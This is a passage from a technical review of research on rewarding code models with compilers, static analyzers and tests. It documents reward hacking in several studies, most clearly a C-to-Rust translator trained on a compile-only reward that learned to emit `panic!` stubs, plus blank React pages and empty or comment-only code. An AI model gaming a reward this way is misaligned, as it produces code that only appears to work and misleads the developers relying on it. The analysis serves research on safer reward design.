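Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) built the dataset for *HexaCoder* from 2,042 programs written by language models in which CodeQL had confirmed a vulnerability. They gave GPT-4 each program with CodeQL's report and a hint about how to fix that type of defect, then ran CodeQL on the repair. They kept the 1,776 repairs (87%) in which CodeQL found nothing wrong. In a smaller trial, CodeQL accepted about 43% of repairs when GPT-4 got neither the report nor the hint, 63% with the report alone and 84% with both.

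Because every repair comes with its vulnerable original, training can concentrate on what changed. HexaCoder uses the loss

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the repair added or replaced token $x_t$, and 0 if the token was already in the original. For a repair of the overflowing `copy_name`, the loss would cover only the missing bounds check. Standard GRPO, which gives every token of a program the same advantage, cannot do this.

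Hajipour and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 350 million to 16 billion parameters and tested them on prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code. The table shows the number of vulnerable programs CodeQL found among the five most likely answers to each prompt, and the percentage of HumanEval problems the models solved within ten attempts.

| Model | Vulnerable programs, before → after | HumanEval, before → after |
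|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | 348 → 105 | 9.9 → 8.4 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 456 → 65 | 22.4 → 21.7 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 473 → 215 | 27.7 → 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 522 → 117 | 70.5 → 72.0 |

The training data accounts for only part of the improvement. In the tests after training, the models also wrote their programs in two steps, first adding any libraries they might need and then writing the code. In a separate Python test with the smallest model, the original model wrote 281 vulnerable programs, the fine-tuned model wrote 174, and the fine-tuned model with two-step writing wrote 81. Two-step writing did not help without fine-tuning, as the original model then wrote 291 vulnerable programs.

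It is less clear how useful the safer programs are. The models kept most of their general ability on HumanEval, but the researchers measured security on different problems, so a model could have avoided some vulnerabilities by doing less of what those prompts asked. CodeQL both chose the training data and graded the results, and it makes many mistakes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) found that only 61% of its verdicts on 1,080 generated programs matched human labels.

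No one tested whether the repaired programs still did their original job. Hajipour and colleagues discarded empty programs and report that GPT-4 usually changed only what the fix needed, but they give no guarantee. In one of their examples, a C function reads a number and returns it doubled. The repaired version checks for overflow and ends the program if it finds one. That may be fine in a small tool, but in a server, one bad input would cause an outage.

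### Preference pairs

With preference pairs, the model also learns from the rejected program. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which for a preferred program $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred program gains probability relative to the rejected one.

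What the model learns depends heavily on how the two programs differ. If the correct `copy_name` is preferred to the overflowing version, the main difference is the bounds check. An analyzer's verdicts would equally support preferring the stub to the overflowing version, but that pair teaches the model to leave out the copy. Pairing a vulnerable program with its repair is therefore safer than pairing any two programs with different verdicts. Adding pairs from ordinary tasks in which the normal program is preferred can help keep the model from adding security code where none is needed.

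Even good pairs don't fully control the result of training, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred program's probability to the rejected one's. Doubling the first and halving the second lowers the loss exactly as much as halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth. In the second case, both programs become less likely, and the lost probability goes to programs that aren't in any pair, which could include stubs.

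*Tuning LLM in Secure Code Generation* (Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from an existing dataset, CodePreference. Svace, a static analyzer developed in Russia, helped choose the test tasks and graded the answers, but the training pairs did not come from its alerts. The results therefore show whether training a model to prefer correct code in general reduces the alerts an analyzer raises on its output.

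The model did somewhat better after retraining. On HumanEval, it solved 86.6% of the problems, up from 84.8% (a gain of three problems), and the share of its answers without a serious Svace alert rose from 96.9% to 98.2%. On 376 harder tasks, the share without a serious alert rose from 69.4% to 75.8%. But the researchers had chosen those tasks because Svace found errors in answers from Qwen models, including the one they later trained. A retrained model might do better on such tasks even if training had only moved its errors to other tasks.

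On a security benchmark, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 41.0% to 38.3% in C, rose from 36.4% to 42.6% in PHP, and barely changed in Python and Java. Pairs labeled by a security analyzer might have given better results, but this experiment could not test that.

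## Training for compilation alone

Researchers have trained models with a compiler as the only reward. In the worst case, a model that had correctly translated more than a quarter of its test functions before this training translated none correctly afterward. In milder cases, the model's code compiled more often but was correct about as often as before.

### The first compiler rewards

CompCoder, a 2022 system, started from CodeGPT, a model of about 124 million parameters. CompCoder's developers noticed that a blank string compiles, which was a problem when the model wrote a whole program from a description. Completing a half-written function offered a similar loophole, because the half the model received sometimes compiled already. According to *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, reinforcement learning is good at exploiting such loopholes.

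The developers therefore used a KL penalty, counted whitespace-only outputs as failures, and set a minimum length (96 tokens for a whole program). They also limited reinforcement learning to 5% of the training data in each epoch and alternated it with ordinary training on human-written code, which pulls the model back toward programs that people would write.

With these restraints, the compile rate rose from 46.8% to 94.5% when the model wrote the last 25 tokens of a Python function, and from 70.3% to 96.2% when it wrote a whole program. Reinforcement learning alone raised the rate for completing functions to 76.5%. The rest of the gain came from a classifier, trained alongside the model to predict whether code would compile, which then picked the best of several candidates.

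The model showed no sign of collapse. On a scale of 0 to 100, the similarity of its code to the human-written code stayed at about 64.5 for completions and rose from 61.8 to 62.7 for whole programs. But nobody tested whether the programs worked. The similarity score is based on how many characters would have to change to match the human version, so a program could score high and still fail because of one wrong character. The compilation check also did little more than confirm that Python could parse the code, so a program that used an undefined variable would pass.

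A year later, Jain and colleagues looked for a way to push the model toward useful code without tests. Their method, RLCF, trains on existing programs, so every prompt comes with a human-written solution $y$. If the model's program $y'$ does not compile, it gets −1, and the researchers cut it off at the first error so that the penalty doesn't fall on the code after it. If it compiles, a second model, called the discriminator, gives each program a score $s$ for how likely it is to be the human solution. The reward is then

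$$r = \tanh\bigl(s(y') - s(y)\bigr)$$

If a stub scores 2 points lower than the human solution, its reward is −0.96, almost as low as the reward for a compile error. A model that switches from failed attempts to stubs therefore gains little reward.

One example in the paper shows why the method needs both the compiler and the discriminator. The model had to complete a Java program that adds three integers and prints "bust" if the sum is at least 22 and "win" otherwise. Trained with the discriminator alone, CodeT5 (770 million parameters) wrote something close to the human solution but with trivial errors. Trained with the compiler alone, it wrote a program that passed every static check but made no sense.

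Jain and colleagues also measured how a compile-only reward affected two models, using simple Java problems with unit tests. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that compiled and the percentage that passed the tests.

| Model | Extra training | Compiles | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | none | 60.7 | 4.5 |
| | compiler only | 72.4 | 3.6 |
| | compiler and discriminator | 71.8 | 5.1 |
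| CodeT5, 770 million | none | 56.4 | 4.2 |
| | compiler only | 61.7 | 4.2 |
| | compiler and discriminator | 62.7 | 6.3 |

With the compile-only reward, the smaller model wrote about a fifth fewer correct programs. The larger model's first-attempt results did not change, and the share of problems it solved within 100 attempts rose from 9.3% to 12.9%. The damage may look small partly because the researchers fine-tuned every model on human solutions to similar problems before testing it, which would have led a model that had learned to write stubs to write real programs again. The discriminator clearly helped only the larger model. Ordinary training on the same Java code brought the smaller one to 5.2%, slightly better than RLCF did.

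### A translator that learned to panic

The clearest case of collapse comes from Feng and colleagues, whose system DepTrans translates C into Rust. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on more than 82,000 examples of translating functions and of finding and repairing errors. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,680 functions, using a reward with a compile term, $1/(1+N_{\text{err}})$, and an alignment term. For 2,370 standalone functions, the alignment term was the share of unit tests passed. The other 310 functions came from real repositories and could not run on their own, so their alignment term was CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

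To find out what each term contributed, the researchers trained four versions of the model, each with different weights on the terms. They tested each version on 145 functions from two open-source projects. Every version received the same help, including information about the code each function depends on and several rounds of repair using the compiler's messages.

| Weights (compile : alignment) | Compiles | Functionally correct | CodeBLEU |
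|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.6% | 28.3% | 58.2 |
| 1 : 0 | 97.9% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
| 0 : 1 | 58.6% | 39.8% | 65.8 |
| 1 : 1 | 60.7% | 43.5% | 65.4 |
| 1 : 2 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 66.5 |

With the compile term alone, 142 of the 145 translations compiled and none worked. The model had learned to write trivial bodies such as `panic!`, which stops the program with an error message. For `copy_name`, such a translation might look like this:

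```rust
pub fn copy_name(pkt: &[u8], out: &mut [u8]) -> i32 {
    panic!("not implemented")
}
```

This stub is unusually easy to write in Rust. The body `return 0;` compiles only if the function returns a number, but `panic!` never returns, so the type checker accepts it in a function with any return type. The compiler warns about the unused parameters, but the reward counts only errors. The stub also has no `unsafe` blocks, so it would satisfy a reward for avoiding them.

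A real translation, by contrast, has to satisfy Rust's rules about types and ownership. Before this training, more than half of the model's translations failed to compile even after several rounds of repair. So an update that rewards compiling will favor the opening tokens of a stub over those of a real attempt, as in the eight-sample example.

The original model had translated about 41 of the functions correctly, but the version trained only for compilation translated none of those correctly. A Rust compiler does not reject working Rust code, so false alarms cannot explain the loss, and training must have fallen far short of the ideal policy.

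The repair rounds did not help either, although in one step a language model compares the Rust code with the C original and looks for differences in behavior. The panicking model probably did this comparison itself, and if so, it was bad at finding the faults in its own translations. CodeBLEU was a weak safeguard, since the model with no correct translations still scored 45.9, compared with 65.4 for the balanced version.

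### Why the compile term still helps

Training on the compile term alone gave very poor results, but adding it to the rest of the reward at equal weight raised the share of correct translations from 39.8% to 43.5% and the share that compiled from 58.6% to 60.7%.

A likely reason is that the compile term separates failures that the alignment term cannot distinguish. A translation with one type error and a translation with twenty both fail every test, but the first gets a better score when errors are counted.

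CodeBLEU doesn't require code to compile, which is a problem for the repository functions. A translation can match the reference almost word for word and still fail to compile because it lacks one import or uses a value after giving up ownership of it. Such an error barely changes the similarity score but lowers the compile term from 1 to 0.5. The version with double weight on alignment had the highest CodeBLEU but translated fewer functions correctly than the balanced version, perhaps because it had learned to imitate the references more closely without getting the details right.

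These differences are small. The balanced version was correct on about five more functions than the version without the compile term, and on about four more than the version with double weight on alignment. Another training run could easily change the order of the three, but the fall from 28.3% to zero is too large to be due to chance.

The collapse also makes some of DepTrans's other results harder to interpret. On 15 Huawei projects without Rust tests, the number that built successfully rose from 3 with the original 7-billion-parameter model to 7 with the balanced version. A model whose code panics everywhere might have produced even more successful builds. On 100 open-source projects with tests, the number that built rose from 11 to 27, but the number that passed all their tests rose only from 2 to 5.

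### Blank web pages

Adding a linter to the compiler does not prevent this kind of failure. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to write small web apps using React, a JavaScript library for web pages. The paper is mainly about giving each token its own advantage, but one experiment varies the reward. The version that took the least compute used only two signals. One was a large penalty for code that did not produce a web page a browser could display without an error. The other subtracted 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning from the linter ESLint.

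With this reward, about 74% of the apps generated from held-out prompts compiled, but they tended to show a blank page. In the paper's example, the task was to build a crop rotation planner. The model wrote a heading and two labeled input boxes, left two strings unclosed, and filled the rest with repeated words, some of which look like scraps of its instructions.

An unclosed string is normally a syntax error, so the pipeline probably accepted some code that it should have rejected. This explains part of the failure, but a stub with valid syntax would still have passed a stricter parser. Similarly, a page containing only a heading would pass a check for blank pages.

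The researchers then added a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge. It read the code and rated it from 0 to 10 for whether the syntax was valid, whether the app did the task and how it was likely to look. The apps' quality improved, and more than 90% of them compiled, a higher rate than when training rewarded compilation alone. This may be because a skeleton app usually compiled, so rewarding only compilation gave the model little incentive to learn React properly. But the judge also rated syntax, so its ratings gave the model extra information about compiling too.

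Adding another judge, which looked at screenshots, improved the pages further but was not necessary. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge of the code is essential, which is a strong claim to base on one training run per setting. These runs also don't rule out that tests of each app's behavior would have worked as well. A judge also introduces new loopholes. To keep the model from avoiding the task by abandoning React, the researchers told the judge to give plain HTML a negative score.

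### Repairing a broken build

As a control, Li and colleagues trained one copy of their 30-billion-parameter repair model with a reward of 1 if the repaired project compiled and 0 if it did not. This copy improved little, but it did not collapse.

This copy's compile rate rose sharply and then declined, and it was less steady than under the reward that also depended on meaning. The share of correct repairs stayed flat or fell slightly. The agent's individual edits also failed more often, which suggests it was getting worse at using its tools. The full method, which rewarded correct repairs and gave more weight to useful steps, raised the share of correct repairs from 38.5% to 53.5%.

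The task leaves plenty of room for shortcuts, since commenting out the line that caused the error can make the code compile just as repairing it would. But the agent still has to find the right place and edit it successfully. A typical C or C++ project in the data has more than 1,300 source files, and a typical fix changes only three lines in one of them. No single short answer works everywhere in the way that `panic!` does in Rust, which may be why the model drifted instead of collapsing.

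Another language model judged which repairs were correct, but bias in that judge against the compile-only version probably does not explain the result. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 360 of 400 repairs that compiled, and agreement was nearly the same for the compile-only version (89 of 100) as for the others (90 or 91 of 100 each).

### How much credit for code that runs

The experiments so far either used the generic check alone or gave it a few fixed weights. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the weight more finely in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, but they checked whether the code runs, not whether it compiles. Their 7-billion-parameter model reads a planning problem, such as how much stock a warehouse should order when demand is random, and writes a Python program that computes the answer. A program earns $w$ if it runs and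 returns a valid kind of answer, and another $1-w$ if the answer is right.

All versions started from the same fine-tuned model, which solved 34.1% of 132 textbook problems. After training with GRPO, they solved:

| Credit for running ($w$) | All problems | 90 easy problems | 42 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.05 | 52.3% | 61.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 66.7% | 40.5% |
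| 0.3 | 53.8% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 53.3% | 38.1% |

Every version improved on the starting model, even the one that gave half the reward for code that merely ran. The best version solved 22 more problems than the version that gave no credit for running and 13 more than the version that gave the most credit for it.

The one-seventh threshold for stubs in the eight-sample example is a case of a general rule. If a group contains $c$ correct programs and $f$ that fail to run, and the rest run but give a wrong answer, GRPO makes the wrong answers more likely only when

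$$w > \frac{c}{c+f}$$

Zhou and colleagues sampled four programs per problem. If one is correct, one runs but is wrong, and two crash, the threshold for the weight on running is one third, so a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 makes the wrong program less likely and a weight of 0.5 makes it more likely. If no program in the group is correct, any positive weight favors code that runs, which is useful when the code is a real attempt but harmful when it is a stub.

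Zhou and colleagues blame reward hacking for the decline at high weights. They think the model wrote simple code that was sure to run instead of working out the problem. That is plausible, but they don't report how often each version's code ran. The pattern of losses also fits this explanation poorly. When the weight was raised from 0.2 to 0.5, the model solved 12 fewer easy problems and only one fewer hard one, although hacking should be most likely where correct answers are rare.

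### What separates a useful nudge from a collapse

None of these projects varied the KL penalty or the length of training in a compile-only run, so some of the conclusions below rely on comparisons across different languages, models and tasks.

The evidence is strongest for the weight of the generic check. If compiling earns the full reward, $w$ is 1 and a stub gains in every group where anything fails. In DepTrans's balanced version, a stub could still earn about half of the maximum reward. By the rule above, that would favor stubs whenever failures outnumber correct programs. Failures did outnumber correct programs before training, yet the model did not collapse. One reason may be that the rule gives every failure zero reward and treats all wrong programs as equal. In DepTrans, failures with few errors earned partial credit, and a translation that passed only some of the tests earned more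 than a stub. Gating gives credit for compiling only to programs that also work, so a stub would earn nothing.

The strength of the starting model matters because the stub competes with the model's real attempts. The two Java models of Jain and colleagues already wrote code that compiled more than half the time, and compile-only training did them little harm. The React model started out much weaker. Its compile rate stayed near zero for about the first 75 steps of ordinary GRPO, even with the judge in the reward, so a skeleton that compiled must have stood out from its other attempts.

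Ordinary fine-tuning can give reinforcement learning a better starting point. In the planning experiment, GRPO brought the fine-tuned model to 58.3%, but raised the original model only from 9.1% to 23.5%. Fine-tuning is not enough, however, when the reward depends only on whether the code compiles. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their model extensively before reinforcement learning, and it still learned to write code that panics.

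A KL penalty offers less protection than it seems to. Li et al. and Zhou et al. both set its strength, $\beta$, to 0.01. At that strength, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a program with a reward of 1 by $e^{100}$ relative to a program with no reward, which is practically no limit. GRPO rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but DepTrans collapsed despite a KL penalty. Limiting the factor to ten would require a $\beta$ of about 0.43, which would hold back useful changes as much as harmful ones.

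CompCoder's other constraints are better targeted. Returning regularly to human-written code during training encourages the model to keep writing real programs. A minimum length is easier to get around, as the web app padded with repeated words suggests.

Shorter training limits how far the model can drift, but the model can still collapse quickly. DepTrans's training made three passes over its 2,680 functions. In the repair experiment, stopping at the early peak would have kept the gain in compile rate but would not have produced more correct repairs. Developers who use such a reward therefore need held-out tests, rather than the compile rate, to decide when to stop training.

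## Training for a clean analyzer report: the effect on functional correctness

A clean static analyzer report is harder to get than a successful compile, because the program must also avoid every pattern on the analyzer's list, though a stub avoids them all. In early runs on PurpleLLaMA, a security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone and got empty code and comments. PurpleLLaMA doesn't measure functional correctness, so its own scores would have shown an improvement.

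REAL trains models with rewards from both an analyzer and unit tests. The study that introduced it compared this method with training on each reward alone, using models of three sizes. Because this comparison separates the two rewards, it gives the clearest evidence of how an analyzer reward affects functional correctness.

### What the detector flags

Yao and colleagues wrote their own security detector for Python after finding CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on one of their task sets. It covers 18 classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software weaknesses. These classes include command injection, unsafe loading of untrusted data, broken cryptography and regular expressions that can take exponential time to run.

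Most of the analysis is the search for paths from sources to sinks described earlier. In this example, user input reaches a database call:

```python
room = input()
query = f"SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room}'"
cur.execute(query)
```

A user who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the query's meaning and gets every price in the table. The detector first rewrites the program to assign each variable only once, which makes each value easy to trace to its source. It then reports the unsanitized path from `input()` to `execute`. A parameterized query, `cur.execute("SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (room,))`, passes because the database treats the user's input as plain data.

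The detector considers the order of statements but does not analyze a function separately for each call. If a program calls a helper once with user input and once with a fixed string, the detector may treat both calls as dangerous. Yao and colleagues found this analysis precise enough for short, self-contained programs. The detector also uses conservative heuristics to recognize sanitizing code, so an unusual but valid safeguard can cause a false alarm. A generic check works poorly for some of the 18 classes. For example, whether authorization is missing depends on which actions the program is supposed to protect.

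The maintainability reward uses the type checker MyPy. In one example, a function converts temperatures but declares the temperature as a string. MyPy reports that the function has no declared return type, an omission that doesn't affect how the program runs. It also reports that the function divides a string by a number, which means that either the declaration is wrong or the program will crash. Any single alert reduces the quality score from 1 to 0, so both alerts count equally.

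### The reward and the tasks

The hybrid reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of unit tests passed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead.

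With equal weights, a correct and clean program earns 1. A clean stub that passes no tests earns 0.5, the same as a correct program with a vulnerability. A gated reward would break this tie. Credit for individual tests steers the model away from stubs, because a clean program that passes half of them earns 0.75.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks:

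| Task set | Training tasks | Test tasks | What the detector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 655 | 164 | 17 classes of weakness |
| SafeSQL | 339 | 85 | SQL injection |
| APPS+ | 2,038 | 519 | types and other maintainability rules |

This APPS+ differs from the dataset of the same name used in StepCoder. Training used PPO with a KL penalty of strength 0.001, a tenth of the value in the repair and planning experiments, so the penalty did little to keep the models near their starting point.

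### One reward at a time

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test tasks where the program passed all unit tests, then the percentage where the detector found nothing.

| Task set and model size | Before | Analyzer only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 12.8 / 36.0 | 7.3 / 92.7 | 73.2 / 14.0 | 58.5 / 79.9 |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 28.0 / 33.5 | 15.9 / 90.2 | 76.8 / 28.0 | 73.8 / 84.8 |
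| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 29.9 / 39.0 | 34.1 / 83.5 | 78.0 / 34.8 | 75.6 / 82.9 |
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion | 41.2 / 54.1 | 35.3 / 100 | 77.6 / 4.7 | 76.5 / 89.4 |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 60.0 / 45.9 | 55.3 / 100 | 85.9 / 8.2 | 84.7 / 100 |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 64.7 / 88.2 | 63.5 / 100 | 87.1 / 5.9 | 85.9 / 100 |
| APPS+, 0.5 billion | 19.7 / 21.8 | 4.4 / 99.8 | 25.0 / 17.3 | 30.6 / 95.6 |
| APPS+, 3 billion | 49.9 / 14.1 | 46.6 / 93.8 | 56.1 / 14.6 | 55.5 / 92.7 |
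| APPS+, 7 billion | 59.0 / 15.8 | 56.5 / 94.4 | 66.7 / 15.0 | 66.7 / 92.3 |

Training for the analyzer alone reduced functional correctness in eight of the nine settings. The smallest model had the worst loss, going from 102 solved tasks to 23 on APPS+. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 20 of the 46 SecCodePLT+ tasks it had solved. These two losses are too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain several of the others, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's loss of a single task on SafeSQL.

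Unlike the C-to-Rust translator, no model fell to zero functional correctness. Yao and colleagues give no count of stubs for these runs, but a smaller share of the smallest model's clean programs worked after training for the analyzer alone. Before training, it wrote 113 clean programs on APPS+, and 26 (23%) worked. Afterward it wrote 518, and only 23 (4%) worked. Filtering the original model's output for clean programs would have given a much higher share of working programs, so the model must have learned to write a different and less useful kind of clean program.

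On SafeSQL, the same model's clean programs were about as likely to work after training (30 of 85) as before (17 of 46). Filtering the untrained model's output for clean programs would produce roughly the same result. The comparison is imprecise, since the model may have written clean code mainly on the easier tasks before training.

Rewarding tests alone had the opposite effect. On SafeSQL, the largest model wrote clean code for 75 of the 85 tasks before training on tests alone, and for only 5 afterward. The tests check whether a query returns the right rows, and an injectable query can do that as well as a safe one.

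That explains why training did not protect the safe pattern, but not why the model abandoned it. Pasting values straight into the query may be slightly easier to get right, because the model doesn't have to match each placeholder with its value, and reinforcement learning can amplify a small advantage like this over many updates. On APPS+, where the detector mostly checks types, training on tests alone hardly changed the clean rate of the two larger models.

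### The joint rates

The table below gives the joint rate, the percentage of tasks whose program passed both the tests and the detector. The last column shows results for copies of the models that the researchers fine-tuned on safe or maintainable reference solutions instead of training with a reward.

| Task set and model size | Before | Analyzer only | Tests only | Both | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
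| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 3.7 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 11.0 | 12.2 | 20.7 | 60.4 | 45.7 |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 11.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 46.3 |
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 35.3 | 2.4 | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 27.1 | 55.3 | 5.9 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 58.8 | 63.5 | 3.5 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| APPS+, 0.5 billion | 5.0 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 29.1 | 18.9 |
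| APPS+, 3 billion | 9.8 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 52.4 | 40.5 |
| APPS+, 7 billion | 10.8 | 54.1 | 12.1 | 62.0 | 46.6 |

The hybrid reward beat both single rewards in every setting, with little loss of functional correctness. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, models trained with both rewards solved nearly as many tasks as those trained on tests alone, with a gap of at most about three points. The main exception was the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, which wrote safer code but lost almost 15 points of functional correctness.

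Although fewer programs worked after training with the analyzer alone, the joint rate of working, alert-free programs rose in eight of the nine settings, because most of the programs that worked before training had alerts. On APPS+, the largest model originally solved 306 tasks, but only 56 of its solutions were clean. After training, it solved 293, and 281 were clean. The model had mostly learned to add types to programs it could already write, which would matter more to a developer who needed typed code than solving 13 fewer tasks.

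Other methods of making generated code more secure also reduce functional correctness. SVEN and SafeCoder, two earlier methods that fine-tune models on secure code, lowered the share of SafeSQL tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model solved from 64.7% to 50.6% and 47.1%, respectively. PromSec, which rewrites the prompt instead of training the model, lowered it to 9.4%. The analyzer-only reward lowered it only to 63.5%.

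### Why the larger models lost less

As with compile-only rewards, replacing real attempts with stubs raises a weaker model's reward more than a stronger model's, because the stronger model can often fix the error the analyzer reports and keep the program.

However, the larger models may also have lost less functional correctness because training changed them less. On SecCodePLT+, the clean rate after analyzer-only training was 92.7% for the smallest model and 83.5% for the largest. Longer training might have raised the largest model's clean rate and further reduced the number of working programs it wrote. The experiment can't settle this because it has only three model sizes and doesn't compare them at equal clean rates.

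The only gain in functional correctness, from 49 to 56 tasks for the largest model on SecCodePLT+, could be chance. It might also come from the −1 penalty for programs that don't run. If the analyzer-only runs kept that penalty, their reward included some information about functional correctness, though an empty program also runs without an error.

The type of fix probably matters as well. Nearly every injection flaw in SafeSQL has the same fix, a parameterized query, which leaves the rest of the program unchanged. All three models reached a 100% clean rate on SafeSQL and lost at most five tasks. SecCodePLT+ mixes 17 kinds of weakness, and for some of them avoiding the sensitive operation may be much easier than learning to do it safely.

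### Safe queries before correct ones

Yao and colleagues also followed one SafeSQL task through training with the hybrid reward, using the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The task requires a query with an "or" condition on price. These simplified lines show the three stages:

```python
# early: unsafe, and AND where the task says "or"
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = '{t}' AND price < {p}")

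# middle: safe, but still the wrong condition
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = ? AND price < ?", (t, p))

# late: safe and correct
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = ? OR price < ?", (t, float(p)))
```

The model learned to use placeholders before it learned to read the condition correctly. The final version also converts the price to a number, which explicitly checks the input. The quality reward levelled off earlier than the reward for passing tests.

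This order makes sense because placeholders work in almost every task in the set, so the model can learn them as a habit, whereas choosing between AND and OR requires reading each task. An analyzer reward is therefore well suited to teaching habits that apply across many programs, but it provides no more information once the model has learned them. After that, the tests in a hybrid reward determine which programs gain probability, while an analyzer-only reward doesn't favor the correct query.

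Sometimes the analyzer gives every program the same score from the start. In the pilot evaluation of *SecureCodeRL*, 40% of the reward was a security score from Bandit, a security linter for Python. Bandit found no problems in any of the generated programs, so they all got full marks for security and the score could not have helped train the model.

### The same detector for training and grading

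The main weakness of the REAL study, shared by the Semgrep and CodeQL filtering studies, is that the detector that supplied the reward also measured the clean rates. The test tasks were new to the models, but the detector had the same blind spots and false alarms as in training. The functional results are more trustworthy because they come from unit tests for new tasks.

The fine-tuned models' results on SecCodePLT+ are a reason to doubt the detector. These models were trained on reference solutions that the dataset treats as safe, and they passed the unit tests on 87–89% of the tasks, yet the detector found only about 51% of their programs clean at all three sizes. The models may have learned to reproduce the solutions without the safeguards. But the detector may also flag a lot of code that resembles the safe solutions, in which case part of REAL's lead comes from learning what the detector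 accepts. REAL's models solved fewer SecCodePLT+ tasks than the fine-tuned ones at every size (75.6% against 86.6% at 7 billion parameters), so their higher joint rates at the two larger sizes depend entirely on the detector's verdicts.

The same problem affects another comparison in the paper. Yao and colleagues replaced the detector in the reward with safety unit tests, which run the program and look for unsafe behavior. On SecCodePLT+ at 7 billion parameters, the model trained with safety tests had a clean rate of 47.0%, against 82.9% for the model trained with the detector. They conclude that the detector is the better reward, but the clean rate was also measured with the detector. A fair comparison would have graded both models on both checks. The model trained with the detector also scored higher on functional correctness (75.6% against 63.4%), which is stronger evidence because neither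 security check measured it.

Later work shows that the concern is justified. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) retested REAL's reward on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a reward based on running attacks did better on held-out tests.

Human reviewers can also check whether a higher automatic score reflects better code. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) compares a model trained with a broad code-quality score in its reward with a control model trained without that score. The model trained with the quality score was at least as good at writing correct code. Experts also rated its code higher in quality without knowing which model had written it, so the improvement in this case was not limited to the automatic score.

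### Analyzer rewards on other models

The closest thing to a replication of the analyzer-only runs comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained each of their four models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,438 hard Python problems with the Pylint score as the only reward. They then measured the percentage of problems the models solved on HumanEval+, MBPP+ (MBPP with extra tests) and LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems:

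| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 84.1 → 78.7 | 70.9 → 69.8 | 29.7 → 30.0 |
| Seed-Coder | 78.7 → 79.3 | 71.2 → 70.9 | 33.4 → 33.7 |
| DiffuCoder | 61.6 → 61.0 | 59.0 → 60.8 | 13.4 → 15.5 |
| Dream-Coder | 64.6 → 68.9 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 17.4 → 18.9 |

The last two are the diffusion models. Dream-Coder improved on every benchmark. The only sizable loss was Qwen2.5-Coder's drop of about nine problems on HumanEval+, though it improved on the original MBPP tests, from 82.5% to 86.2%. Ouyang and colleagues call static checking a strong alternative to tests, which seems fair for these benchmarks, although each result comes from a single training run.

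The small losses agree with REAL's results at 7 billion parameters, but the reward was also different. Pylint gives a graded score, so a model can gain by removing one alert from a real program, whereas REAL's detector gives no reward until the last alert is gone. The average Pylint reward also stayed well below its maximum throughout training, so the models can't have settled on a stub with a perfect score, though more training might have led them to one. The researchers didn't run an analyzer on the programs from the final tests, so the experiment shows that training preserved functional correctness, but not that it taught the models to write cleaner code.

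An easier check, which rewarded any code that Python could parse, did more damage. It lowered DiffuCoder's score on HumanEval+ from 61.6% to 44.5%, though the two left-to-right models changed little. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are more prone to reward hacking because they write answers of a fixed length, so they can't respond to the reward by writing more or less. The researchers did not test this explanation.

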